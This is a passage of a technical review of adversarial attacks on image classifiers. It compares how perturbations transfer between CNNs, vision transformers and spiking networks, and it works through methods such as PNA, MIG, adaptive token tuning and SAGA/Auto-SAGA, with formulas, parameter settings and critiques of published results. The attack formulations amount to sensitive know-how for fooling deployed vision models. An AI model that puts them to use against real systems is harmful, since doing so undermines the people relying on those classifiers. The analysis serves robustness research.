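Another explanation is that CNNs and ViTs are sensitive to different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies in an image are gradual changes across large areas, and high frequencies are fine textures and sharp edges. Wang, Gao and Xu measured the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy in the models' gradients and found it was 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16. They argue that an attack on a CNN uses much of its perturbation budget on texture, which affects a ViT less.

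Aldahdooh and colleagues reported the reverse in 2021. In their plots, ResNet perturbations were concentrated in the low frequencies and ViT perturbations were spread over the whole spectrum. However, the plots show perturbations of individual sample images, and they describe exceptions for some attacks. The 2021 study also measured finished perturbations, while the newer one measured gradients. The two can have different spectra because FGSM and PGD keep only the signs of the gradient. Another result from the 2021 study fits the newer measurement better. Smoothing the image or compressing it as a JPEG, both of which mainly remove high frequencies, did little to repair adversarial examples made on plain ViTs.

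Some of the results in *Season* test the explanation more directly. One of the attacks in the comparison, TI, blurs the source's gradient before each step and so suppresses its high frequencies. With ResNet-50 as the source, these were the success rates:

| Target | MIM | TI (blurred gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 90.4% | 75.2% |
| Swin | 45.7% | 31.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.3% | 29.3% |

Blurring made the attack weaker against ResNet-101 and Swin but not against the ViT, which is consistent with fine detail mattering little to the ViT. But the blurred attack also puts more of the same budget into low-frequency changes, and it didn't fool the ViT any more often, so a CNN's low-frequency perturbations apparently don't transfer very well to a ViT either.

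Wang, Gao and Xu's method updates the two frequency ranges separately and keeps them from interfering with each other. It raised MIM's success against ViT-B/16 from 29.3% to 34.8%, but it also helped against ResNet-101. In a smaller test with five CNNs as sources, it changed the average over all eight targets by between −0.6 and +3.6 percentage points. Hwang and colleagues found that their similarity scores hardly depended on frequency, since scores from low-frequency PGD correlated strongly with those from ordinary PGD. If a mismatch in fine texture were the main reason for the gap, limiting the attack to low frequencies should have changed which models share weaknesses. Frequency probably explains part of the gap, but not most of it.

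### Training matters more than the family labels suggest

Hwang and colleagues also compared models that had the same architecture but different training. They give the results as averages of logarithms. Converted back into percentages, the typical transfer rates are roughly these:

| Difference between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Optimiser settings | 57% | 68% |
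| Training method | 26% | 31% |

The last row covers changes such as different data augmentation or learning without labels. The corresponding rate over all pairs of the 69 architectures was about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training, which is true of these averages. But two copies of ResNet-50 with different training methods already share far fewer weaknesses than two that differ only in their starting weights. The 15% also reflects some differences in training between the 69 models, so one can't attribute all of it to architecture. (It includes pairs of close relatives as well, so the rate between a CNN and a ViT is probably lower.)

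The finding makes the gap between BiT models and ResNets less surprising, since only the BiT models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. In the black-box test with 10% of the training images and VGG-16 as the source, ResNet-56 classified 22.6% of the adversarial examples correctly, BiT-101x3 66.1% and ViT-B-16 79.9%. BiT-101x3 is a CNN like ResNet-56, but its accuracy was much closer to that of ViT-B-16, which was also pre-trained.

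On ImageNet, where the ResNets had also learned from large photographs, adversarial examples made on ResNets fooled BiT models 40% of the time on average, compared with 17% on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was twice as large on ImageNet, but that can't be the only reason, because the average success rate of examples transferred from ViTs to BiT models fell from 50% to 33%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pre-training. BiT-101x3 is much bigger and more accurate than ResNet-56, and the larger BiT model in the ImageNet tests was not BiT-101x3. A proper test would train one architecture to the same accuracy with and without ImageNet-21K. Without that test, the specific role of pre-training remains a reasonable conjecture.

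Adversarial training gives clearer evidence that training affects transfer between families. Awad and colleagues found that examples made on adversarially trained models reduced the target's accuracy more than examples made on normally trained models, both from CNNs to ViTs and from ViTs to CNNs. Transfer improved even though the source and target architectures still differed.

### Do spikes make a network different?

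Converted SNNs help separate the effect of spikes from the effect of learned weights because they keep the original network's weights. In the twelve-model study by Xu and colleagues, adversarial examples made on ResNet-20 fooled the SNNs converted from ResNet-20 more often than they fooled the ordinary VGG-16, which has different weights and no spikes. Different weights therefore reduced transfer more than spikes did. The number of time steps in the target SNN had little effect on transfer.

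A converted SNN computes nearly the same function as the network it was converted from, so it should share most of that network's weaknesses. The shuffling test by Bu and colleagues suggests that their directly trained SNN also relied mainly on firing rates, although directly trained SNNs could in principle use spikes in a way that no CNN imitates.

In the twelve-model study, adversarial examples made on CNNs fooled the directly trained VGG somewhat less often than they fooled another CNN. Separately learned weights and a different training method could easily account for that difference, but neither obviously explains the much lower rates for the SEW ResNet. Those could be due to its design, its sparse gradient, or an accident of one training run. Training several copies of the same network, with and without spikes, would help to distinguish these explanations.

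## Can a better attack on one model close the gap?

Transfer rates may be low because FGSM, PGD and MIM make poor use of the source model, rather than because of architecture or training. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) found that standard attacks transferred poorly from ViTs, even large ones, and claimed that this is "only due to the sub-optimal attack procedures". Others attribute poor transfer to the architectures. Mahmood and colleagues conjectured that ViTs don't learn to act like CNNs, and the developers of newer attacks often explain their weaker results against CNNs by structural differences.

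If weak attacks were the only cause of the gap, a better attack on a ViT would fool CNNs about as often as it fools other transformers at the same budget. Naseer and colleagues claim only that weak attacks explain why ViT examples transferred poorly to any target, including other ViTs. That could be true even if a better attack still fooled transformers more often than CNNs.

Except where noted, the attacks in this section use a single source model, ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255.

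### One transformer as twelve classifiers

A standard ViT has a vector called the class token in addition to its patch vectors. Each block updates this token with information from the patches, and the final classifier uses only the last version. A standard attack computes the loss from the classifier's output, so earlier versions of the token affect the perturbation only indirectly.

Naseer and colleagues pass the class token from every block through the same final classifier. This turns a network of $n$ blocks into $n$ classifiers $F_1, \dots, F_n$, which they call a self-ensemble. The attack raises the sum of the classifiers' losses, $\sum_k L(F_k(x_{adv}), y)$. The final classifier was trained only on the class token from the last block, and in DeiT, which has twelve blocks, the first six classifiers had almost no accuracy.

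Token refinement is meant to fix this by adding a small module after each block. The module passes the class token through a linear layer and the patch vectors through a convolutional block, then sums the results. Naseer and colleagues freeze the original network and train only these modules, for one pass over the ImageNet training set.

Their best evidence comes from comparing source models of different sizes. With plain MIM, 44.7% of the examples from DeiT-B fooled ResNet-152, slightly fewer than the 45.6% from DeiT-T, which has about a seventeenth of the parameters. With refined tokens, the rates were 70.2% for DeiT-B and 54.0% for DeiT-T. The larger model evidently shared weaknesses with the CNN that plain MIM had missed.

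The self-ensemble alone didn't narrow the gap between families. With DeiT-B as the source, it raised MIM's average from 65.4% to 76.6% against five transformers and from 45.4% to 55.3% against four CNNs. Adding refinement raised these averages to 85.4% and 71.2%, a larger gain against the CNNs. Because the refinement module contains a convolution, part of that gain may come from making the source more like a CNN. This would fit the earlier finding that examples from a ViT-ResNet hybrid transferred unusually well to CNNs.

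### Leaving out attention gradients and patches

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, changed the gradient instead. The output of one attention head is $Z' = A(ZW^V)$, where $Z$ holds the incoming vectors, $W^V$ is the value matrix and $A$ holds the attention weights. A small change in $Z$ affects the output in two ways:

$$dZ' = A\,(dZ)\,W^V + (dA)\,ZW^V$$

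The first term is the change in the values, and the second is the change in how much attention each patch receives. The Pay No Attention attack (PNA) drops the second term by treating the attention weights as constants during backpropagation, and leaves the forward pass unchanged. The resulting gradient is less accurate, but the attacker hopes that the missing part was specific to the source model.

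A second component, PatchOut, applies the perturbation to a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step, so that the result doesn't depend on one particular combination of patches. The attack also rewards perturbations for being longer in the Euclidean sense. With ViT-B/16 as the source, the components had these effects on average success:

| Components | Other transformers | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain iterative attack) | 27.0% | 10.6% |
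| PatchOut | 34.9% | 12.6% |
| Length reward | 37.8% | 16.6% |
| PNA | 42.5% | 18.8% |
| All three | 59.2% | 36.2% |

PNA helped most, but the length reward alone did nearly as well, so some of the improvement probably comes from using more of the permitted budget rather than from treating transformers differently. The success rate against CNNs more than tripled, but the gap between the two groups of targets grew from 16 to 23 percentage points.

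Wei and colleagues also tested the self-ensemble without token refinement on four source models. Its success rate against CNNs averaged 15%, barely above the plain iterative attack's 14%. Two of the sources, PiT and Visformer, have few or no class tokens to build the ensemble from, so the attack's success depends on the type of transformer.

### Averaging gradients over darker copies

In 2023, Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, presented an attack that works on CNNs as well as ViTs. Momentum integrated gradients (MIG) replaces the gradient in MIM with an average over a series of images between a baseline $b$, usually a black image, and the current image $x$:

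$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s}\frac{\partial f\big(b + \tfrac{k}{s}(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $f$ is the model's output and $s$ is 20. With a black baseline, the attack computes gradients for 20 copies of the image, at brightness levels from 5% to 100%. The factor $x_i - b_i$ is never negative, so the sign of the average gradient determines which way a pixel moves, apart from momentum. With 25 steps, this takes 500 gradient computations per image.

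Ma and colleagues attribute the method's success partly to implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input also have the same integrated gradients. But ordinary gradients have this property too, because a function's derivative doesn't depend on how a network implements the function, so it can't explain an advantage over them. The method may instead work because averaging removes irregularities in the gradient that other models don't share.

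The averaging improves transfer. When Ma and colleagues removed it but kept the momentum, examples from Inception-v4 fooled ViT-L 16.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the full attack. For examples from DeiT-B, the rate was 60.2% without averaging and 87.9% with it. Awad and colleagues later got consistent results when they tested MIG.

### Adaptive token tuning

The strongest of the older methods is from 2024. Ming, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, started from an earlier attack that sets the largest gradients inside each layer to zero, because extreme values tend to tie the perturbation to the source. They thought that this discards useful information, so they shrink those gradients instead, multiplying them by

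$$\gamma + \lambda\left(1 - \sqrt{\Phi_l / \Phi_{l+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi_l$ is the variance of the gradients in layer $l$ and $\Phi_{l+1}$ that in the next layer. They set γ to 0.5 and λ to 0.01. The adjustment between layers is therefore tiny. If the variance in one layer is four times that in the next, the factor is 0.49 instead of 0.50. Larger values of λ made the variance smoother but didn't always improve transfer.

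The attack also weakens the gradients through attention and, for three of the four source models, cuts them in the deeper layers, which resembles PNA. Finally, it leaves out more and more patches as it proceeds, though at first it tends to keep those that matter most to the source model's decision. With ViT-B/16 as the source, changing only the attention gradients raised average success from 49.9% to 70.4% against transformers and from 29.1% to 43.3% against CNNs. With all the changes, the averages were 80.3% and 54.1%.

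The choice of source model mattered as much as the method. With the CNN-like Visformer as the source, the full attack succeeded 84.4% of the time against CNNs and 76.4% against other transformers, whereas attacks from transformers usually succeed more often against other transformers than against CNNs.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network, the generator, to produce the perturbations. The attack, dSVA, uses two ViTs trained on unlabelled images: DINO, which learned to produce similar features for different views of an image, and MAE, which learned to fill in missing patches. The generator learns to make the ViTs' internal features for the altered image as different as possible from those for the original. After one pass over ImageNet's 1.28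 million training images, it can perturb a new image without computing gradients.

With two source models and a budget of only 10/255, dSVA averaged 91.7% against six CNNs and 63.6% against five transformers. With MAE alone, it still averaged 83.4% and 48.1%. An attack on a ViT can thus fool CNNs more often than transformers. However, none of the five transformers was a plain ViT, and the generator is a ResNet, which may favour patterns that affect CNNs.

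The same study offers a useful comparison for an older generator method, CDA. When its source was the CNN DenseNet-169, CDA averaged 85.9% against the CNNs and 41.0% against the transformers. With ViT-B/16 as the source, the averages were 84.7% and 63.6%. The source's architecture therefore made a large difference to transformer targets even though the attack method was the same. It made hardly any difference to CNN targets. (Another generator method, BIA, did worse against both groups with the ViT as its source, so this pattern isn't general.)

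*Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, a 2026 conference paper by Zheng, Li and Liu, presents A-SAGE, an attack designed both to cause errors and to falsify the heatmap that shows which parts of an image led to the model's decision. To falsify the heatmap, it spreads the source model's attention more evenly across the patches and shifts relevance from the important patches to the background.

With the transformer CaiT-S as the source, A-SAGE fooled ViT-B 79.4% of the time, but ResNet-50 only 49.7% and ResNet-101 41.2%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between global attention and local convolution. Architecture can't be the whole reason, because with ViT-B/16 as the source, plain MIM, a simpler attack, fooled ResNet-50 35.0% of the time, while A-SAGE fooled it 21.6% of the time.

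The 79.4% also doesn't show progress since 2024. Adaptive token tuning had already reached 93.6% from CaiT-S to ViT-B/16, even without leaving out patches. The two studies are hard to compare because their results for the same standard attack differ widely. For MIM from CaiT-S to ViT-B, Zheng and colleagues report 14.8% and Ming and colleagues 70.9%, at the same nominal budget. The difference in steps (12 and 10) can hardly explain this gap. An improvement over a baseline is therefore only meaningful within one study.

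### Do attack rankings hold for other networks?

Researchers tested many transfer attacks only on CNNs when developing them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) re-tested twelve attacks on 18 models: four CNNs, seven transformers, four converted SNNs and three dynamic networks. The dynamic networks are based on CNNs. They first classify a shrunken image, then examine smaller regions until the prediction's confidence is high enough.

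They used 5,000 images and 40-step attacks. Their rate counts only examples that fooled the source, which makes little difference here because nearly all did. The following averages are for ResNet-50 as the source:

| Attack | Other CNNs | Transformers | Converted SNNs | Dynamic networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34.0% | 3.4% | 45.4% | 8.4% |
| TI (blurs the gradient) | 28.8% | 4.6% | 48.1% | 26.0% |
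| MIM | 52.2% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 20.1% |
| IR (reduces interactions within the perturbation) | 59.3% | 9.9% | 60.2% | 16.5% |
| DI (randomly resizes and pads the image) | 68.4% | 9.5% | 66.5% | 23.5% |
| SGM (favours gradients through skip connections) | 70.8% | 16.3% | 68.7% | 23.6% |
| LinBP (ignores nonlinear functions when backpropagating) | 80.0% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 23.3% |

The ranking of attacks against CNNs did not hold for other types of model. LinBP was the best attack against other CNNs, but SGM was better against transformers. TI was the worst against other CNNs but the best against dynamic networks. IR did better than MIM against CNNs and transformers but worse against the other two groups.

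The two attacks designed for transformers did better. With ViT-B/16 as the source, the self-ensemble raised PGD's average success against CNNs from 11.6% to 18.1%, and PNA raised it to 17.9%. However, the self-ensemble lowered PGD's success against Swin from 14.0% to 9.6% and against ViT-L from 36.4% to 32.0%. These results come from Yu and colleagues' own table and contradict their statement that both attacks improve transfer to every target. PNA was usually better against CNNs, while the self-ensemble was better against the SNNs.

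The SNN rates may be inflated, because Yu and colleagues selected images that their seven source models labelled correctly. None of these models was an SNN, so the SNNs' ordinary errors count as successful attacks. With MIM, ViT-B/16 examples fooled VGG-16 39.3% of the time and a spiking network converted from a VGG-16 62.3% of the time. Yu and colleagues attribute the high SNN rates to the weakness of spiking neurons, whereas Xu and colleagues had found almost equal rates for converted SNNs and the networks they were converted from. Yu and colleagues also tested no directly trained SNNs.

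Yu and colleagues conclude that tests on CNNs alone overestimate transfer, and the table supports this. Their best result came from DI on ViT-B/16. Each image fooled an average of 9.4 of the 18 models, which include the source, and 5.6% of the images fooled all 18. With ResNet-50 as the source, the best method fooled all 18 models with 1.2% of the images. The abstract's claim that no single adversarial example transfers to all the models is too strong given these results. Targeted attacks hardly transferred, with rates near zero for most models and methods.

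### How much of the gap is left?

The next table shows how often attacks crafted on transformers at 16/255 succeed, on average, against other transformers and against CNNs. Each row comes from a single study. The results for adaptive token tuning and for the attack by Wei and colleagues are averaged over the same four source models.

| New attack and source | MIM, transformers | MIM, CNNs | New attack, transformers | New attack, CNNs |
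|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined self-ensemble with MIM, DeiT-B | 65.4% | 45.4% | 85.4% | 71.2% |
| PNA and PatchOut, four sources | 49.1% | 35.6% | 58.7% | 42.6% |
| MIG, DeiT-B | 68.0% | 51.1% | 89.9% | 81.2% |
| Adaptive token tuning, four sources | 49.8% | 36.4% | 84.3% | 73.0% |
| A-SAGE, CaiT-S | 35.1% | 27.5% | 86.9% | 45.5% |

Naseer and colleagues were right that weak attacks explain much of the low transfer from ViTs. Adaptive token tuning doubled MIM's success rate against CNNs, and MIG raised it from 51% to 81%. A defender who relied on the 2021 rates would seriously underestimate the risk from attacks crafted on a ViT.

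The gap between transformer and CNN targets shrank much less. It fell from 20 to 14 points with the refined self-ensemble, from 17 to 9 with MIG and from 13 to 11 with adaptive token tuning. It grew slightly with PNA and PatchOut, and from 8 to 41 points with A-SAGE. The smallest remaining gap came from an attack on DeiT-B that combined refined tokens with momentum and random resizing, which averaged 88.8% against transformers and 85.2% against CNNs.

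Part of the narrowing may be a ceiling effect, because a success rate already near 90% has little room to rise. The failure rates in the study by Ma and colleagues suggest this, since the relative gap between them grew with the better attack. An example made on DeiT-B with MIM was about 1.5 times as likely to fail against a CNN as against a transformer, and one made with MIG was almost 1.9 times as likely. A fairer test would lower the budget of the better attack until its success rate against transformers matched that of MIM, and then compare the two attacks' success rates against CNNs.

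In the other direction, from CNNs to transformers, the gap in percentage points has grown. Averaged over three CNN sources, MIG raised success from 48.8% to 84.2% against CNNs and from 26.3% to 56.9% against transformers, so the gap grew from 23 to 27 points. Only the source models were checked for classifying the original images correctly, but ordinary errors can't account for much of the 56.9%, since plain PGD from VGG-19 produced error rates of only 7% to 13% in the same transformers. In Yu and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 as the source, the gap grew from 31 points with PGD to 69 with LinBP.

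These results therefore don't support the claim that the gap is "only due to" weak attacks. For examples transferred from transformers to CNNs, better attacks have removed between a sixth and a half of the gap in the more favourable comparisons above, and nearly all of it in the best case. For examples transferred from CNNs to transformers, better attacks have made many more succeed, but these examples still work much better against other CNNs.

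## How does one attack optimise against several known models at once?

An attacker who has the weights of every model doesn't need to rely on transfer. They can compute a separate gradient for each model at every step and search for one perturbation that raises all the losses together. The usual way is to maximise a weighted sum of the losses within a single perturbation budget:

$$\max_{\|x_{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_m \alpha_m L_m(x_{adv},y)$$

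Here $\alpha_m$ is the weight that the attacker gives to model $m$. The attack takes small steps as PGD does, but follows the sign of the combined gradient:

$$x^{(i+1)} = P\Big(x^{(i)} + \epsilon_s\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m g_m\Big)\Big)$$

where $g_m$ is the gradient of model $m$'s loss with respect to the pixels and $\epsilon_s$ is the step size. With one model, this is ordinary PGD. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the sign unchanged, so with two models only the ratio of the weights matters.

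### Can one perturbation serve two unrelated gradients?

Low transfer between two models might suggest that no small perturbation fools both. A rough calculation shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that the two gradients are independent, that their entries follow a normal distribution around zero, and that their typical sizes are $s_1$ and $s_2$. A step along the sign of $g_1$ alone leaves the second model's loss about where it was, because half of the signs are wrong for that model. A step along the combined gradient raises the first model's loss by

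$$\frac{\alpha_1 s_1}{\sqrt{\alpha_1^2 s_1^2+\alpha_2^2 s_2^2}}$$

of what a white-box step on that model alone would achieve, if the loss is roughly linear. When $\alpha_1 s_1 = \alpha_2 s_2$, this share is $1/\sqrt2$, or 71%, for each model. If a white-box step on either model raises its loss by five times the amount needed to change the label, as in the earlier example, the shared step easily fools both. With $n$ balanced models the share is $1/\sqrt n$, so it falls to half with four models.

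However, $\alpha_1 s_1$ and $\alpha_2 s_2$ must be balanced. If $\alpha_1 s_1$ is 1,500 times as large as $\alpha_2 s_2$, the second model's loss rises by only 0.07% as much as it would under a white-box step, and the attacker is in effect attacking only the first model. Real gradients are not independent normal variables, and they change as the attack proceeds, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

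### SAGA and the attention map

Mahmood and colleagues developed the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA) to find out whether a ViT and a CNN together could withstand a white-box attacker, given how few examples transferred between them. SAGA follows the sign of a blended gradient:

$$G_{blend} = \sum_{k\in K}\alpha_k\, g_k + \sum_{v\in V}\alpha_v\,(g_v\odot\phi_v)$$

$K$ is the set of CNNs, $V$ is the set of ViTs, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The only transformer-specific part is $\phi_v$, a map that estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the ViT's output through self-attention.

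SAGA computes this map by attention rollout. Each attention head has a matrix $W$ whose rows show how one patch distributes its attention over all the patches. Rollout averages these matrices over the heads of a layer and mixes the average half and half with the identity matrix $I$. The identity stands for the skip connection, which carries each patch's vector past the attention step unchanged. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together and applies the result to the image:

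$$\phi_v = \Big(\prod_{l=1}^{n_l}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n_h}\big(0.5\,W_{l,i}+0.5\,I\big)\Big]\Big)\odot x$$

For example, an image might have only two patches and a network two identical layers. If the first patch gives 90% of its attention to itself and 10% to the second, averaging its attention row with the identity matrix gives 0.95 and 0.05. If the second patch gives 40% to the first and 60% to itself, its row becomes 0.20 and 0.80. When the two layers' matrices are multiplied, the first patch accounts for 91% of the output at its own position and 35% of the output at the other.

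The printed formula sums over the attention heads, whereas the text describes averaging over them. In a deep network, summing would multiply the ViT's gradient by a very large constant. The formula also omits a resizing step. The product has a row and a column for each patch, so the attacker must reduce it to one value per patch and stretch the result to the size of the image before multiplying.

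The map has no negative values, because attention weights, the identity matrix and pixel values are all at least zero. A positive weight and a non-negative map can't reverse the sign of a gradient. They therefore change nothing against a single ViT, except that a completely black pixel has a map value of zero and stays where it is. Against several models, the weights and the map matter only at pixels where the gradients' signs conflict, where they determine which model's gradient prevails.

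### One disputed pixel

Suppose that the gradient of the loss at one pixel is −3 for the CNN and +0.002 for the ViT. Darkening the pixel slightly would raise the CNN's loss but lower the ViT's.

| Weight of CNN | Weight of ViT | Attention map | Blended gradient | Change to the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.499 | darker |
| 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 1 | +0.0014 | brighter |
| 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.2 | −0.0002 | darker |

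With equal weights, the CNN's gradient is 1,500 times as large as the ViT's and determines the pixel's direction. With the second pair of weights, the ViT's gradient determines it, unless the pixel lies in a patch with a map value below about 0.3, in which case the CNN's does. The sign function discards the size of the combined gradient, so the pixel moves by a full step in all three cases.

With the second pair of weights, the CNN's gradient still sets the direction of change at some pixels where the two models' gradients have opposite signs. At another pixel, the CNN's gradient might be −20 and the ViT's still +0.002. The blended gradient would then be about −0.002, and the pixel would get darker. The attacker looks for a ratio of weights that lets each gradient set the direction at enough pixels for both models to fail.

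A difference of 1,500 times may seem contrived, but the ordinary loss function can easily produce it. With two classes, let $F$ be the lead of the correct class, meaning its score minus the other class's score, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}$$

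Suppose brightening the pixel lowers the ViT's lead at a rate of 2 and raises the CNN's lead at a rate of 3, so it affects both leads by similar amounts. If the ViT still gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, its loss gradient is only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. If the attack has already fooled the CNN and $p$ is near zero, the CNN's loss gradient is about −3. An attack with equal weights can therefore use most of its allowed perturbation on a model it has already fooled while hardly affecting the other. This probably explains part of the imbalance in real attacks, although the models' gradients can also differ in size from the start.

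### SAGA's results with equal and tuned weights

The attacker sets SAGA's weights by hand. The separate results for each model in the supplemental material for *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* show the effect of this choice. The ViT in every pair is ViT-L-16. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies because SAGA's published results don't include joint rates.

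| Dataset and CNN | Weights, ViT / CNN | ViT accuracy | CNN accuracy | Average success rate | Possible joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BiT-101x3 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 94.9% | 0.1% | 52.5% | 5.0% to 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10, BiT-101x3 | 0.9998 / 0.0002 | 27.3% | 24.7% | 74.0% | 48.0% to 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 7.3% | 38.3% | 77.2% | 54.4% to 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 15.1% | 14.8% | 85.0% | 70.1% to 84.9% |
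| CIFAR-100, BiT-101x3 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 3.7% | 48.9% | 73.7% | 47.4% to 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100, BiT-101x3 | 0.9985 / 0.0015 | 16.7% | 14.5% | 84.4% | 68.8% to 83.3% |
| ImageNet, BiT-152x4 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 56.7% | 0.2% | 71.5% | 43.1% to 43.3% |
| ImageNet, BiT-152x4 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 13.3% | 12.0% | 87.3% | 74.7% to 86.7% |

On CIFAR-10, SAGA with equal weights fooled BiT-101x3 on nearly every image but rarely fooled the ViT. Tuning the weights raised the average success rate across the two models from 52.5% to 74.0%, and the share of images that fooled both from about 5% to at least 48%. The average is a poor measure of the equal-weight attack because an attack that always fools one model averages 50% even if it never fools the other.

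The BiT-101x3 gradient matters even at a weight of 0.0002. Standard attacks on ViT-L-16 alone produced examples that fooled BiT-101x3 at most 44.7% of the time, compared with 75.3% when the attack included the BiT gradient at that weight.

Which model needs the larger weight depends on the pair, so there is no fixed correction for ViTs or for CNNs. When the ViT was paired with BiT-101x3, the attacker had to favour the ViT about 5,000 to 1. With ResNet-164, equal weights already fooled the ViT on 92.7% of the images, and the attacker had to favour the ResNet 99 to 1.

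The two accuracies in the equal-weight row for CIFAR-100 were probably swapped. As reported, the ViT was the model that was fooled, yet moving nearly all the weight to it made it more accurate and the BiT model less accurate, the opposite of what the method should do. Swapping the two values back would make the row agree with the other two ViT and BiT pairs and would not change the average.

For ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues give an average success rate of 91.8% in their main text, but the accuracies in their supplement imply 87.3%. The two sources agree for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The lower ImageNet figure seems safer because it follows from separate results for the two models.

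Attacking two models with equal weights can work less well than attacking one of them alone. White-box MIM fooled ViT-L-16 on 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images, and the best transfer rate from ViT-L-16 to BiT-101x3 was 44.7%, so an attack on the ViT alone would average about 69% against the pair. This rough estimate combines separate tests, but it is well above the 52.5% for SAGA with equal weights and not far below the 74.0% for tuned SAGA. Tuned SAGA still has a clear advantage in fooling both models with the same image, which the attack on the ViT alone can do at most 44.7% of the time.

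How much the attention map contributes is unclear. Mahmood and colleagues found that SAGA did better on all three datasets than a basic attack that adds the models' gradients, but the basic attack lacks both the tuned weights and the map. The weights may account for most of the improvement, since changing them alone made a large difference. Testing an attack with tuned weights and no map would show how much the map adds.

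### Auto-SAGA adjusts the weights as it goes

SAGA's weights are hard to choose because the attacker must tune them for each set of models, then use the same values for every image and step. Xu and colleagues developed Auto-SAGA to avoid this. It updates the weights after each step and gives each model a separate weight for each colour channel of each pixel in each image.

The attack needs a measure of how close a model is to failing. It uses the lead of the correct class:

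$$F = \max\Big(Z_y-\max_{j\ne y}Z_j,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z_j$ is the model's score for class $j$ before the scores are converted to probabilities, and $Z_y$ is the score for the correct class. With $\kappa = 0$, the value used in the experiments, $F$ is positive while the model classifies the image correctly and stays at zero once it doesn't, so a model that the attack has fooled has no further effect on $F$.

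The attacker wants $F$ to fall, so each weight moves against its gradient:

$$\alpha_m^{(i+1)}=\alpha_m^{(i)}-r\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\alpha_m^{(i)}},\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_m}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{adv}}\odot\frac{\partial x_{adv}}{\partial\alpha_m}$$

Here $r$ is a learning rate. The second equation is the chain rule, since a weight can affect $F$ only through the image. Its last factor causes a problem because each step contains the sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so a small change in a weight seems to have no effect. The same problem arises with spikes.

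The solution is also the same as for spikes. Let $z=\sum_j\alpha_j\,\beta_j\odot g_j$ be the blended gradient, where $\beta_j$ is the attention map for a ViT and a matrix of ones for any other model. For the weight update only, the attack replaces $\mathrm{sign}(z)$ with the smooth function $\tanh(uz)$, where $u$ sets the steepness. The derivative of $\tanh(uz)$ with respect to $z$ is $u\,\mathrm{sech}^2(uz)$, and the derivative of $z$ with respect to $\alpha_m$ is $\beta_m\odot g_m$. Multiplying these by the step size gives

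$$\frac{\partial x_{adv}}{\partial\alpha_m}\approx u\,\epsilon_s\,\mathrm{sech}^2\Big(u\sum_j\alpha_j\,\beta_j\odot g_j\Big)\odot\beta_m\odot g_m$$

By the chain rule, the weights should appear inside $\mathrm{sech}^2$, but the published equation omits them. Because $\mathrm{sech}^2$ is always positive, this changes the size of an update but not its direction.

One can also work out what the updates do to the next step. The published formula for $F$ doesn't say which model it refers to. Assume that $F$ is the sum of the leads over all the models, and that the gradients hardly change from one step to the next. The update then changes the blended gradient at each pixel by

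$$\Delta z\approx -\,r\,u\,\epsilon_s\,\mathrm{sech}^2(uz)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{adv}}\sum_m(\beta_m g_m)^2$$

Only the factor $-\partial F/\partial x_{adv}$ in this formula can be negative. On this reading, the update always moves a pixel in the direction that lowers $F$, and because only models that still classify the image correctly contribute to $F$, the attack shifts towards those models.

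In the example above, the CNN had already failed, and brightening the disputed pixel lowered the ViT's lead at a rate of 2. Suppose the models start with equal weights, every map value and $u$ equal 1, $\epsilon_s = 0.005$ and $r = 10{,}000$. Since $\mathrm{sech}^2(1.499)$ is 0.18, the gradient for the CNN's weight is about −2 × 0.005 × 0.18 × −3 = 0.0054, and the weight falls from 0.5 to about −54. The blended gradient changes from −1.5 to about +161, so the next step brightens the pixel, as an attack on the ViT requires.

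The weight ends up negative in this example because nothing in the update rule keeps it positive. Auto-SAGA's weights can therefore reverse a model's gradient, whereas SAGA's only set the balance between the models. If this reading is right, the adaptive weights are an indirect way of attacking $F$. An attack that followed the sign of $-\partial F/\partial x_{adv}$ without any weights might work as well, but Xu and colleagues don't include one in their comparisons.

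### MDSE also chooses among surrogate gradients

In a later version of the same paper, Xu and colleagues replaced Auto-SAGA with the Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation attack (MDSE). It keeps the adaptive weights but no longer relies on one surrogate gradient for each SNN. At every step, it tries several surrogates and keeps the one whose step would raise the loss most:

$$u^{(i)}=\arg\max_{u\in U}\,L\big(x^{(i)}_{adv}+A(u)\big)$$

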